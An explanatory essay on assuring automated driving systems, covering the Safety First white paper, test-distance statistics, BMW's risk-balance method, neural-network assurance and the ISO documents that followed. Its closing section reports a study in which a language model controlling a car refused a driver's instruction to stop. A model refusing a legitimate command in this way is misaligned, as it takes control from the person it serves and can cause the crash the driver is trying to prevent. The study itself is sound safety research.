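The companies had reason to expect a positive balance if people cause nearly all crashes. Wood and colleagues cited the US regulator for the claim that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, and German statistics in which people are at least partly responsible for over 98%. The 94% claim is disputed and a poor basis for a forecast. It comes from a survey in which investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, usually the last failure in a chain of events rather than the whole cause. In Tempe, for instance, the last failure was arguably the operator's, but Uber's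 decisions had contributed to the crash. Even a correct figure for how often people fail would not show how often a machine would have done better in the same situation, or what new mistakes it would make.

The paper's other statistics show that human drivers crash fairly rarely, and an ADS has to drive farther between crashes than they do. A driver in Germany covers about 300,000 km between crashes of any severity and 700,000 km in a lifetime, which works out to two or three crashes. The mean distance between fatal crashes is 228 million km in the United States and 661 million km on the Autobahn.

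### From twelve principles to an architecture

Wood and colleagues worked down from the goal, first collecting twelve principles from publications by governments, insurers and crash investigators. These cover safe operation, the ODD, handovers that the person starts, handovers that the vehicle starts, the user's responsibilities, the effects of automation on the driver, behaviour in traffic, a "safety layer" that recognises the system's limits, security, data recording, protection of the occupants in a crash, and safety assessment. Most are short and general. The principle on behaviour in traffic, for example, requires the vehicle to be predictable and easy to understand for other road users, and to take account of the traffic rules.

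*Safety First for Automated Driving* then set out what an ADS must be able to do to comply, drawing on functional safety, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and cybersecurity. The SOTIF document that ISO had just published covered only Levels 1 and 2, so the white paper extended its reasoning to Levels 3 and 4. It listed thirteen capabilities in two groups. The system can do without a "fail-safe" capability (FS), because the loss matters little or because a "fail-degraded" capability (FD) covers it. The FD capabilities must keep working at some level after a failure, until the vehicle reaches a state in which the ADS can switch off.

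| Code | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| FS_1 | Determine its location, including whether it is inside the ODD |
| FS_2 | Perceive relevant objects nearby |
| FS_3 | Predict what those objects will do |
| FS_4 | Make a collision-free and lawful driving plan |
| FS_5 | Carry out the plan correctly |
| FS_6 | Communicate and interact with other road users |
| FS_7 | Notice when it is not performing as specified |
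| FD_1 | Ensure that the operator can control the vehicle as far as the automation level requires |
| FD_2 | Notice when the degraded mode is unavailable |
| FD_3 | Change modes safely and keep the operator aware of the current one |
| FD_4 | React to poor performance or failures by degrading |
| FD_5 | Reduce performance to suit the failure |
| FD_6 | Drive in the degraded mode within its tighter limits |

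A matrix links every capability to the principles it serves. The paper then lists twenty "elements", the parts that put the capabilities into practice, such as sensors, a detailed map, drive planning, brakes and steering, monitors and the power supply. For perception, Wood and colleagues wanted at least two and preferably three kinds of sensor, because their weaknesses differ. Cameras are good at classifying objects but work less well in bad weather, radar works well in bad weather, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is precise but moderately sensitive to conditions.

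The prediction element (FS_3) is an example of the judgement the paper leaves to engineers. Predicting the worst from everyone would make a car brake so often that it became a hazard, while predicting that everyone would obey the rules would make it hit those who did not. Wood and colleagues therefore asked for predictions of the worst *reasonable* behaviour. The car may cross a junction on green without stopping, because other drivers can be expected to stop at red, but in a city it must allow for pedestrians who cross against the lights, whereas Uber's software had made no such allowance for jaywalkers.

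Finally, *Safety First for Automated Driving* connected the elements into a generic architecture, in the order signals flow from sensing through planning to acting. It added monitors for performance and failures, and called for the system to keep at least a degraded capability if any single element fails. Duplicate elements should differ in design so that one cause cannot disable both. As a last check, the paper matched capabilities to elements so that none of either was left unassigned.

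This kind of traceability exposes omissions, such as a missing element for handling mode changes, before anyone drives the car. But a complete matrix doesn't show whether a camera performs well enough, and Wood and colleagues described the capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### What the Highway Pilot does when a sensor fails

The paper applies the method to four imaginary products: a Traffic Jam Pilot, a Highway Pilot, an Urban Pilot and a Car Park Pilot. The Highway Pilot is a Level 3 system for privately owned cars. It can change lanes and drive at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways, by day or night, through roadworks and in moderate rain or snow. A licensed driver must be ready to take over.

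If dirt covers one of an automated car's sensors, the principle of safe operation applies. A system that loses a safety-related function must compensate and bring the vehicle to a safe state, or give the driver enough time to take over. To do this, the car needs the capabilities to detect that it no longer senses its surroundings as well as specified (FS_7), respond by degrading (FD_4), and keep driving within tighter limits (FD_6).

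Among the elements, a monitor detects the loss and alerts the ADS Mode Manager, the component that determines which mode the car should be in. For the degraded mode, the architecture gives the Highway Pilot a second set of sensors, with its own sensor fusion, prediction, planning and motion control, and a second set of actuators to steer and brake.

The Mode Manager then selects a minimal risk manoeuvre, which takes the car from one state to another with a tolerable level of risk. Engineers usually reserve "minimal risk condition" for a standstill, but Wood and colleagues widened it to include limited operation and a takeover by the driver. For the dirty sensor, the manoeuvre is to slow to 80 km/h and stay in lane. If someone cleans the sensor and all capabilities return, the car may resume normal driving. At the end of the ODD, the car asks the driver to take over and, if nobody responds,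 brakes to a stop in its lane.

The last of these manoeuvres is the hardest to defend, because a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers whoever comes up behind it. In one version of the stop, the car follows the last valid path it calculated, which Wood and colleagues say carries a certain risk of leaving the lane. They judged that outcome very unlikely and the mode "free of unreasonable risk", but gave no number for either. They presumably had rare scenarios like this in mind when they wanted to allow a slightly negative balance.

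### Five problems of testing

To show that the derived design works, developers need verification and validation (V&V), which means checking that the system meets its specification and that the specified system is safe in real use. Wood and colleagues identified five V&V problems that are absent or less severe in driver assistance.

The most important is to demonstrate a positive risk balance statistically when no driver is supervising. In a Level 2 car, testers can concentrate on the steering and brakes and on selected worst cases, because a person watches the road. For Levels 3 and 4 they have to test the driving itself, in far more situations than anyone could try. Wood and colleagues answered with a mixture of methods:

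- **Real-world driving:** test cars carry reference sensors as well as their own, so that engineers can compare what the system perceived with what was there.
- **Scenario tests:** engineers replay recorded journeys through new software, simulate traffic, inject faults into real electronics, and stage dangerous situations on a proving ground.
- **Field monitoring:** after release, the company watches for scenarios it had not considered and gains statistical confidence as the distance grows.

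Each method makes up for a weakness in another. Heavy fog, for instance, is hard to produce on a proving ground, and a simulation of fog is only as good as its model of the sensors. *Safety First for Automated Driving* therefore calls for developers to validate simulations too, by comparing each simplified model with a more realistic one, and the most realistic with actual driving. It still describes statistical safety as difficult to argue directly from simulated results.

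The second problem is handing control back to a person. A driver may misunderstand which mode the car is in, or lose the habit of paying attention after months of automated driving. Wood and colleagues proposed a sequence of tests that exposes people gradually. The company first uses simulation to identify the worst traffic situations, which volunteers then face in a driving simulator. Proving-ground trials follow, first with a safety driver, then with experts, and then with trained customers, as speeds and conditions become more demanding. The company repeats these steps on public roads. Customers then use the full system with less training while the company monitors the fleet.

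Automated cars will also create situations that do not yet exist in traffic, for example when two makers' systems meet, or when pedestrians learn that such cars always give way. Accident databases don't contain these situations, so *Safety First for Automated Driving* suggested simulating whole fleets of automated vehicles among ordinary traffic, and varying the cars' behaviour because manufacturers will make different choices. It also suggested having people drive among such vehicles in simulators and on the road.

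Software updates and replaced parts will produce many configurations over a car's life, and developers have to verify and validate each one. Retesting everything would be impractical, so Wood and colleagues asked for records detailed enough to trace a change in a single line of code to every capability it affects. Engineers can then repeat only the tests the change affects. This works if the records are complete and the parts are separate. The second condition is hard to meet with a neural network.

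Machine learning is the fifth problem, because engineers cannot break a trained network into parts and test them one by one. *Safety First for Automated Driving* therefore proposes a controlled development process as well as testing, which it sets out in an appendix on neural networks.

### How far a test car would have to drive

A simple calculation shows why developers cannot rely on road tests alone. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, with a mean distance *D* between them, the probability of driving a distance *d* without one is

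*P* = e^(−*d*/*D*)

A developer who wants 95% confidence that an ADS drives at least as well as people needs this probability to be 5% or less for a system that only just matches them. That gives *d* = *D* × ln 20, or about three times *D*. The same rule applies to any kind of event.

| Comparison | Mean distance between events | Distance without an event for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, United States | 228 million km | About 680 million km |
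| Fatal crashes, Autobahn | 661 million km | About 2 billion km |
| Crashes of any severity, Germany | 300,000 km | About 900,000 km |

These are the most favourable cases because they assume the test cars have no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the factor would rise from 3.0 to about 4.7, and the Autobahn distance to 3.1 billion km.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, concluded in *Driving to Safety* that cars would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the study, reported that matching this rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death, and the rule of three gives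 the same answer. This distance is lower than the 680 million km above because the American figures behind the two estimates do not match. Both could be right only if each fatal crash killed about one and a half people on average. The figures probably cover different years or different roads.

Measuring the death rate requires many more miles than setting an upper limit on it. Estimating the rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

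In December 2025, someone on a mailing list for safety engineers asked, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, why only 100 cars were assumed, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would need only 14 years. That is true, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released its product. In the same thread, Jones (2025) quoted Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who pointed out that the calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Wood and colleagues made the same assumption when they advised developers to change the design as little as possible once validation had begun, since every change means repeating the tests it affects.

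In the white paper, Wood and colleagues quoted and accepted Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, but they suggested "several million kilometers" of real driving for the Highway Pilot. Even 10 million km would be half a percent of the 2 billion km needed for the Autobahn. Driving 10 million km without a fatal crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that fatal crashes happen less often than once every 3.3 million km, which is 200 times the human rate. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

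Wood and colleagues chose the figure by reasoning that a Level 3 system should get at least as much road testing as a good Level 2 system, not by calculating risk. The analogy is weak because a Level 2 system has a driver to catch its mistakes. The distance is more useful for assessing minor crashes, though a low rate of these does not guarantee a low rate of fatal ones. Several million kilometres without a crash of any kind would be good evidence that the Highway Pilot has fewer crashes than the average German driver. Motorway driving would be a stricter and more appropriate comparison, because it has fewer crashes per kilometre than driving in general.

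### Whether the other methods close the gap

Wood and colleagues relied on other evidence to make up the difference. One technique divides driving into equivalence classes, groups of situations so similar that a few tests can stand for all of them. Engineers describe each situation in six layers, from the street layout and signs to other road users, weather and digital information. If they know how often each class occurs and how often the system fails in it, they can calculate the total risk without waiting for rare events. The technique greatly reduces the driving needed, but it assumes that no class is missing and that the system treats all the situations in a class alike. Tests of pedestrians in dark clothing, for example, would not cover a man in a dinosaur costume if the system responded to him differently.

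Breaking the system into parts can reduce the testing needed even further. If two sensor channels each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. A developer could test each channel tens of thousands of times without having to observe a joint failure. But if low sun or spray blinds both channels together, the joint failure rate might be closer to one in 10,000. Safety First for Automated Driving therefore asked for reasonable evidence that the failures are independent.

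They also suggested leading measures, which are warning signs that occur far more often than crashes. Running a red light on an empty road hurts nobody, but a system that does it will eventually hit someone. Such measures help a company compare two versions of its software. To convert them into deaths per kilometre, though, the company needs to know how the warning signs relate to crashes, and that relationship may be different for automated cars than for human-driven ones.

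The methods narrow the gap by replacing some test driving with assumptions. This is sensible, since engineers cannot drive 2 billion km before every launch and can examine the assumptions instead. But the white paper has no worked example that combines simulation, scenario tests and road driving into one estimate for the Highway Pilot, and it sets no required level of confidence. Wood and colleagues wrote that the next version should supply confidence levels and combinations of tests.

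### Which human driver?

All these calculations depend on the figure for the average human driver, which has no single value. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, the slide presentation, acknowledges that average performance differs between Europe, the United States and China, and also by road type, weather and the driver's age. The Autobahn figure is 2.9 times the American one, so a Highway Pilot could have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as human drivers do on the Autobahn and still match the American average. Wood and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by comparing performance within the same ODD. But an ODD can be so specific, such as motorways in moderate rain with no roadworks, that nobody has crash statistics for it.

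The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so an ADS might beat that average and still crash where a sober, attentive driver would not. The alternative is to compare it with a good driver, and in 2021 the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping adopted a "competent and careful" driver as its model. This standard is more demanding and probably closer to what a passenger expects, but crash statistics cover all drivers, so developers have to model the careful driver.

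The average for human driving now reflects guard rails, automatic emergency braking and other protections as well as the drivers themselves. If an ADS is safer only than people driving older cars, someone buying a new car with good driver assistance may be no safer with the ADS.

### BMW's method for estimating the balance

BMW, one of the eleven companies, later turned the goal into a procedure. After looking at other industries, its engineers modeled the procedure on the approval of medicines in Europe, where companies also have to weigh benefits against harms on limited evidence. The manufacturer defines the problem, objectives and alternatives, estimates the consequences, weighs the trade-offs and reports the uncertainties. The regulator then decides how much risk to tolerate and whether the decision is consistent with earlier ones.

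The measure of safety is the distance *m* that cars cover in a year, divided by the number of crashes *n*:

*SP* = *m* / *n*

The balance is positive if *SP* is higher for the automated system than for human drivers. BMW calculated the human figure from crashes on German motorways that involved a passenger car, whoever was at fault. It included some crashes outside the ODD because it wanted to give the system credit for preventing them. For example, a system limited to 130 km/h would prevent a crash at 180 km/h by never driving that fast.

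BMW found that the distance human drivers covered between fatal crashes varied by year, from 591 to 782 million km, so two companies that began in different years might set quite different targets for the same product. BMW proposed averaging five years and adding two standard deviations, so that the system would have to beat the average clearly. A further safety factor would cover uncertainty about sensors, simulations and expert guesses. BMW's engineers did not specify a value for this factor, but noted that drug developers use a factor of ten when they set doses.

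During development, engineers divide the overall target among driving scenarios. Lane changes, for example, get their own maximum number of crashes per hour. Before release, engineers simulate traffic with and without the ADS to estimate how dangerous each scenario is. They also estimate how often each scenario arises, because an automated car changes the traffic around it.

BMW tried this on an illustrative Level 3 motorway system that could not change lanes. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the system braked at 2 m/s², which from 130 km/h means 18 seconds and about 325 m before the car stops in its lane. The simulation gave mixed results:

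- The risk of a crash fell by 57.3% when another car cut in, and by 11.5% when passing a motorway entrance.
- Other cars cut in more often, probably because the system left a larger gap in front.
- The risk rose in some cases where the system braked to a stop and the driver did not take over.
- At the end of a traffic jam, or with a pedestrian on the motorway, the system did no better than people or slightly worse, although collisions with the pedestrian were less severe.

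When each type of conflict was weighted by its frequency in the national statistics, the estimated result was 31.8% fewer crashes. The overall balance was positive even though results were worse for some types of conflict, as Wood and colleagues had anticipated. The reduction is also far smaller than one might expect from the 94% claim. The estimate depends on a model of how people drive, and BMW's engineers acknowledged that such models still needed work.

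A manufacturer can confirm a forecast like this only in real traffic, and that takes time. BMW imagined a manufacturer that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each covering 5,000 km a year on motorways with the system engaged. If they crashed as often as human drivers, the fleet would have about 280 crashes in five years, 33 of them with injuries. That would be enough to detect a large change in the overall crash rate. But the cars would have covered only about 310 million km, less than half the mean distance between fatal crashes on the Autobahn. At the same rate of sales, the fleet would need more than twelve years to reach 2 billion km, even if no car were ever scrapped. By then the manufacturer would have updated the software many times, so the early kilometres would be evidence about a version no longer in use.

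## Assuring neural networks in cars: the 2019 appendix and the ISO documents that followed

Engineers had less established practice to draw on for machine learning than for the other four testing problems in *Safety First for Automated Driving*. Wood and colleagues wrote that existing standards did not solve the problem of assuring the safety of artificial intelligence, and they devoted Appendix B to deep neural networks. The appendix opens with a disclaimer that it offers possible solutions and a brief survey of research, and that companies should expect to revise it as the technology advances.

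The appendix follows a network through four stages: define, specify, develop and evaluate, and deploy and monitor. Each stage produces artifacts (documents, data or code) that become evidence in the vehicle's safety case. Developing ordinary software also produces artifacts, such as requirements and test reports, but a network needs additional ones because its training examples largely take the place of a written specification.

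| Stage | Main artifacts | What they help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Specifications of the dataset, the labels, the network's requirements and its performance measures | The requirements suit the vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Specify | Labelled datasets, reports on their quality and coverage, a specification of the architecture, code for supervising the network | The data represent the ODD, and the system can tolerate some of the network's errors |
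| Develop and evaluate | Training records, chosen settings, test reports, details of how engineers compressed the network | The network meets its requirements on data it has not seen |
| Deploy and monitor | Reports on performance, rare cases and changes in the input | The earlier findings still hold in traffic |

Wood and colleagues used 3D object detection as their example. The network receives camera images, lidar measurements or both, and draws a box around each object it finds. For each box it gives a position, dimensions, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence level.

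### What the detector has to learn

In the first stage, engineers turn the car's safety requirements into properties they can measure in a network. They have to decide which types of object the detector must find, how reliably, and whether only in the car's own lane or also in the next lane and on the shoulder. Wood and colleagues suggested measuring speed, accuracy on test data, and robustness to disturbances, including deliberate attacks. They set no target values and did not explain how to derive a required detection rate from a positive risk balance.

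Engineers then assemble three separate datasets. The network learns from the training set, developers check its progress on the validation set, and they hold back the testing set until training is over. The datasets should cover the ODD, with enough difficult cases such as pedestrians at night or in bad weather. They should also include scenes without the objects the network must detect, so that it learns not to raise false alarms. Developers can fill gaps with altered or synthetic images, but Wood and colleagues wanted most of the data to be real.

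Requiring coverage is easier than measuring it. The appendix lists size, position, pose and clothing as attributes of a pedestrian, and background, weather, lighting and obstruction as attributes of the scene. Ten attributes with four values each produce more than a million combinations. A coverage report also omits any attribute that nobody thought to list.

Wood and colleagues recommended spreading the data evenly over these attributes. This helps a network learn rare cases, but it makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and 5% of the pedestrians a car meets are out at night. A test set split equally between day and night would give a miss rate of 5.5%, while the rate on the road would be about 1.5%. Engineers have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs before using them to estimate risk.

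Labeling errors also make test results less reliable. People mark the objects in each image or correct boxes proposed by another network. They may overlook an object, choose the wrong class, or draw two boxes around one pedestrian partly hidden by a lamp post. If the testing set contains the same kinds of mistakes as the training set, a network can score well by repeating them.

The choice of classes also matters. Networks perform poorly on classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "child" and "grown-up person". But if the only class is "dynamic object", the path-planning software cannot predict how the object is likely to move. Annotators also have to follow the same rule on whether a person on a Segway is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

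### Uncertainty, observers and the doer/checker design

No dataset removes all errors, so the second stage also includes designing the software around the network. One tool is an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world, as when fog hides half of an object. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, and developers can reduce it with more data or better training.

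The appendix cites Monte Carlo dropout as a way to measure uncertainty while the network is running. The software runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off, and compares the answers. If *p*ₖ is the set of class probabilities from run *k*, and *p̄* is their average, a common estimate of the epistemic part is

*H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ₖ)

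where *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability is spread over the classes. Suppose every run gives a 50% chance of a pedestrian and a 50% chance of a bicycle. Both terms equal 1 bit and the difference is zero, so the ambiguity lies in the image. If half the runs are certain of a pedestrian and half are certain of a bicycle, the average is still 50–50, but the difference is 1 bit. More training on similar images might then help. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, since all of them use the same training and may repeat the same mistake.

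*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) incorporates such estimates into the safety case. Its example is an object detector for automated valet parking. The method expresses the claims and evidence in a formal vocabulary so that software can calculate confidence in the claims from evidence about the network and its operation.

Wood and colleagues also proposed "observers", programs that run in parallel with the network and supervise it. An observer can check whether objects have plausible sizes and movements, whether an image resembles the training data, or whether the network is responding to a sensible part of the image. A plausibility check might have flagged the object in Tempe whose classification kept switching between vehicle and unknown. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, an observer that compares a system's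 behaviour with formal safety specifications. It can detect only violations of those specifications, and it logs each one so that developers can improve the model or the specification.

The doer/checker design, which the appendix took from a 2018 paper by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner, gives supervision more authority. Engineers specify a safe region of behaviour, and a complex component, the doer, drives the car within it. If the doer's output falls below the required level of integrity, a checker intervenes.

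The doer might be a network that proposes a path, and the checker a short conventional program that calculates whether the car could stop before the nearest obstacle on it. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the braking distance is *v*²/2*a*. At 50 km/h and 7 m/s², that is about 14 m, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes respond. Engineers can inspect and test this program by the methods of ISO 26262 much more easily than they can the network.

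The checker still needs accurate information about where obstacles are. If it relies on the same detector as the doer, and that detector has missed a pedestrian, it will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. The design therefore works better for a learned planner than for learned perception, unless the checker has its own source of information, such as a separate radar. Wood and colleagues also warned that engineers must specify the boundary between doer and checker precisely. If the boundary is too loose, the checker acts too late, and if it is too strict, the car brakes repeatedly for no reason.

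### Training and testing

During training, software adjusts the network to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The loss is usually an average over many examples. Wood and colleagues pointed out that it does not necessarily reflect safety requirements. In a simple loss, missing a parked car 100 m away may add as much to the total as missing a child in front of the bumper. Developers can add terms that penalise dangerous errors more heavily, but they still have to test the trained network against the safety requirements.

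When the network fails on validation data, the developers add more examples of that kind to the training set and train it again. The testing set has to stay independent of this process. If the developers keep correcting failures they find in the final test, the network gradually fits the test and its score no longer predicts its performance on the road.

The network that passes may also differ from the one in the car. To fit it on the car's computer, engineers often remove less important parameters or store parameters with less precision. This compression can considerably affect robustness, so Wood and colleagues asked developers to keep tracking the safety measures throughout. They also wanted companies to disclose any "transfer learning", in which a network starts from what another has learned, possibly for a different task or sensor. The records should include even the random seeds, the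 numbers that fix the chance elements of training.

### Four problems after release

Wood and colleagues identified four weaknesses of networks that make monitoring necessary once the car is in traffic.

| Weakness | Proposed monitoring |
|---|---|
| A network cannot detect "unknown unknowns" | Look for new objects, behaviour and traffic rules, and keep collecting data |
| It tends to report high confidence even in unclear situations | Look for new concepts in the input, and for bias across the fleet |
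| It does not necessarily base decisions on meaningful features | Run observers in the car, and look for bias across the fleet |
| Its performance can change with minor changes in the input | Compare incoming data with the training data, and keep collecting data |

The inability to recognise the unknown follows from how a classifier produces its answers. It usually converts internal scores *z* into probabilities with the formula

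*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a network knows only pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles, and a kangaroo happens to produce scores of 5, 1 and 0. The network reports a pedestrian with a probability of about 98%, because "none of these" is not among its options. Developers can add a class for other objects, but the network has to learn that from examples too. A detector may also draw no box at all, which leaves the car with no warning that it has missed something.

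Checks on the input help because they separately test whether the scene resembles the training data. However, they can flag a harmless image because it is unusual, or miss a rare danger in a familiar-looking one. When monitoring finds a problem, the company can improve a safety mechanism, retrain the network or narrow the ODD. It must then decide how much of the system to validate again.

### The networks left out

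Appendix B covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the desired answer. It excludes reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning, in which the system looks for patterns in unlabeled data. Wood and colleagues chose supervised learning because it was the most common kind in automated driving.

Wood and colleagues also excluded end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into control commands. Researchers had demonstrated one in 2016, but the group recommended separate modules because these are easier for developers and assessors to understand. With a separate detector, an engineer can compare each bounding box with the pedestrian's actual position. An end-to-end network may not produce boxes, so if it steers wrongly, the engineer may not be able to tell whether it failed to see the pedestrian or misjudged where she was going.

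End-to-end networks also change what labels mean. Developers often train these networks to imitate human drivers, so the "correct answer" is whatever a driver did, although several other responses may have been equally safe. This limits the usefulness of detection rates and labelling guides. The doer/checker design is less affected, because a checker can assess a proposed path without knowing how the network produced it.

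In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examined later systems that use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions and explanations. Models such as SimLingo and LMDrive perform well in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They can also follow instructions, which introduces a hazard that Appendix B did not cover, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

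Yu and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo with a method they call RAISE. They first applied the hazard analysis and risk ratings from ISO 26262 to five functions of the system in nine situations, such as overtaking, making a U-turn and reversing. They also listed safe events, because a car could avoid following bad instructions by refusing all of them, but it would then be useless.

From this analysis they made two reusable patterns of argument, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. An algorithm fills in the patterns, divides each claim into smaller ones, and looks for evidence to support the lowest-level claims. The top claim of the resulting safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in a simulator, with a camera as its only sensor. This shows that engineers can organise an argument about an end-to-end model around its behaviour,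 but it does not establish how SimLingo would behave on a road. The model's explanations cannot establish that either, since a plausible explanation may not be the real cause of an action.

### From technical report to technical specification

In December 2020, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804), which covers much the same material as the white paper. It follows the same order, from principles through capabilities and elements to an architecture. It lists the same five testing problems, and its Annex B has the same title as the white paper's Appendix B. One change is that it aims to avoid unreasonable risk as well as to achieve a positive risk balance. Lower total risk does not guarantee that unreasonable risk is avoided.

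ISO withdrew the technical report ISO/TR 4804 on 29 April 2025 and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements. ISO/TS 5083 covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation. It has requirements and recommendations for defining the driving feature, choosing criteria for acceptable risk, deriving safety requirements from those criteria, and verifying and validating the design. It also covers work after release, including monitoring the vehicles, managing changes and dealing with crashes.

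The specification lets the developer set the level of acceptable risk. It gives a quantitative risk balance as an "example solution", along with validation by calculating collision rates. An annex of about 17 pages on machine learning applies the approach of a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, to automated driving. The annex is informative, so it contains guidance, not requirements.

ISO exempted systems that were already in operation or development when the specification came out, so the driverless cars then on the road did not have to meet it even if their makers adopted it for new products. By December 2025, less than eight months after publication, ISO had marked the document for revision.

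### ISO/PAS 8800 and the remaining errors

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, the document that the annex applies, on 13 December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses to publish guidance before a full international standard is ready. The document covers AI in safety-related systems of all series-production road vehicles except mopeds, whether or not they drive themselves. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it with ISO 26262 to a learned estimator of battery charge.

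ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448, which covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) had already treated a network's weaknesses as a SOTIF problem, since they arise in a system otherwise free of faults. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how causes lead to errors in the AI and then to hazardous behaviour. Developers use this model to derive requirements and ways to reduce risk.

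ISO/PAS 8800 has a full clause on data, where Appendix B had a few pages. Developers analyse what could make a dataset unsafe, set requirements for it, and then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift in attention from the implementation to the data and tools. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to generate synthetic edge cases that expose gaps in the data and the model, but lets them choose the method.

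*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists four sources of safety requirements for the network: its purpose, the safety requirements inherited from the vehicle, the range of inputs it may receive, and weaknesses found in operation. Because of the last source, the process is a loop in which developers collect data from the field, periodically reassess the safety argument and, where necessary, retrain, revalidate and reapprove the network before putting it back in cars.

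The ISO document does not set a limit on residual errors. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own safety argument, combining measured targets with qualitative reasons. The document leaves the analysis of the vehicle's hazards to the other standards.

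That division of labour leaves a difficult step in between, which is to convert the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done this, which is not the case for Level 3 systems.

As a simplified example of the conversion, suppose a company accepts one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million km, and a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 1,000 km. The car may then hit the pedestrian in one of every 100,000 such encounters. If a separate emergency system prevents nine out of ten collisions after the detector has missed someone, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 10,000. About 30,000 representative, independent encounters without a miss would support that rate with 95% confidence.

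A test of that size is feasible, unlike hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. But the target is only as good as the assumptions about how often pedestrians step out and how well the emergency system works when the detector fails.

### A language model at the controls

ISO/PAS 8800 is open to any AI method, so it does not exclude large models. However, ISO states in its description of the scope that the document focuses on established kinds of machine learning and does not cover particular methods in detail, even deep neural networks. The table of contents has no heading for foundation models.

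In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tried to apply the existing standards to a language model. They noted that carmakers had indicated plans to build such models into autonomous control. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model usually has no control over its training data and little access to its workings, so it cannot obtain many of the artifacts in Appendix B, such as the dataset specification and the training records.

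The researchers built a safety argument around one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes. One was latency, a long-standing engineering problem that they treated under ISO 21448. The other was a failure of value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour in line with human values and with what people intend the system to do. The document covers it in a few short sections and suggests methods such as adversarial testing, ethical frameworks and specifying values. If the model comes from an outside supplier, specifying values may just mean writing instructions in plain language, with no assurance that the model will follow them.

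Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's spoken command and uses a language model to turn it into a program that operates the vehicle. They tried four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Using a laptop microphone, they gave each model the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park.

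Some models answered in less than 0.1 seconds, but some that do better at other tasks took many seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3 m in a tenth of a second and 83 m in three seconds. The models also made consistent errors in the programs they wrote, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Developers train general-purpose models to decline requests that seem dangerous. An unnecessary refusal does little harm in a chat window, but in a moving car it can cause the crash the driver is trying to prevent.

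The researchers designed the experiment only to find out whether such failures exist, and it was too small to estimate how often they would occur in traffic. Faster models may solve the latency problem, but the refusal is harder to fix because the carmaker would have to correct behaviour that came from someone else's training. Feakins and colleagues marked parts of their safety argument as incomplete, including the claim that a monitor would catch unsafe output, since it was unclear how such a monitor would work.

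*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but finds that the available standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. A technical report on applying it to automotive use cases has been under way since June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

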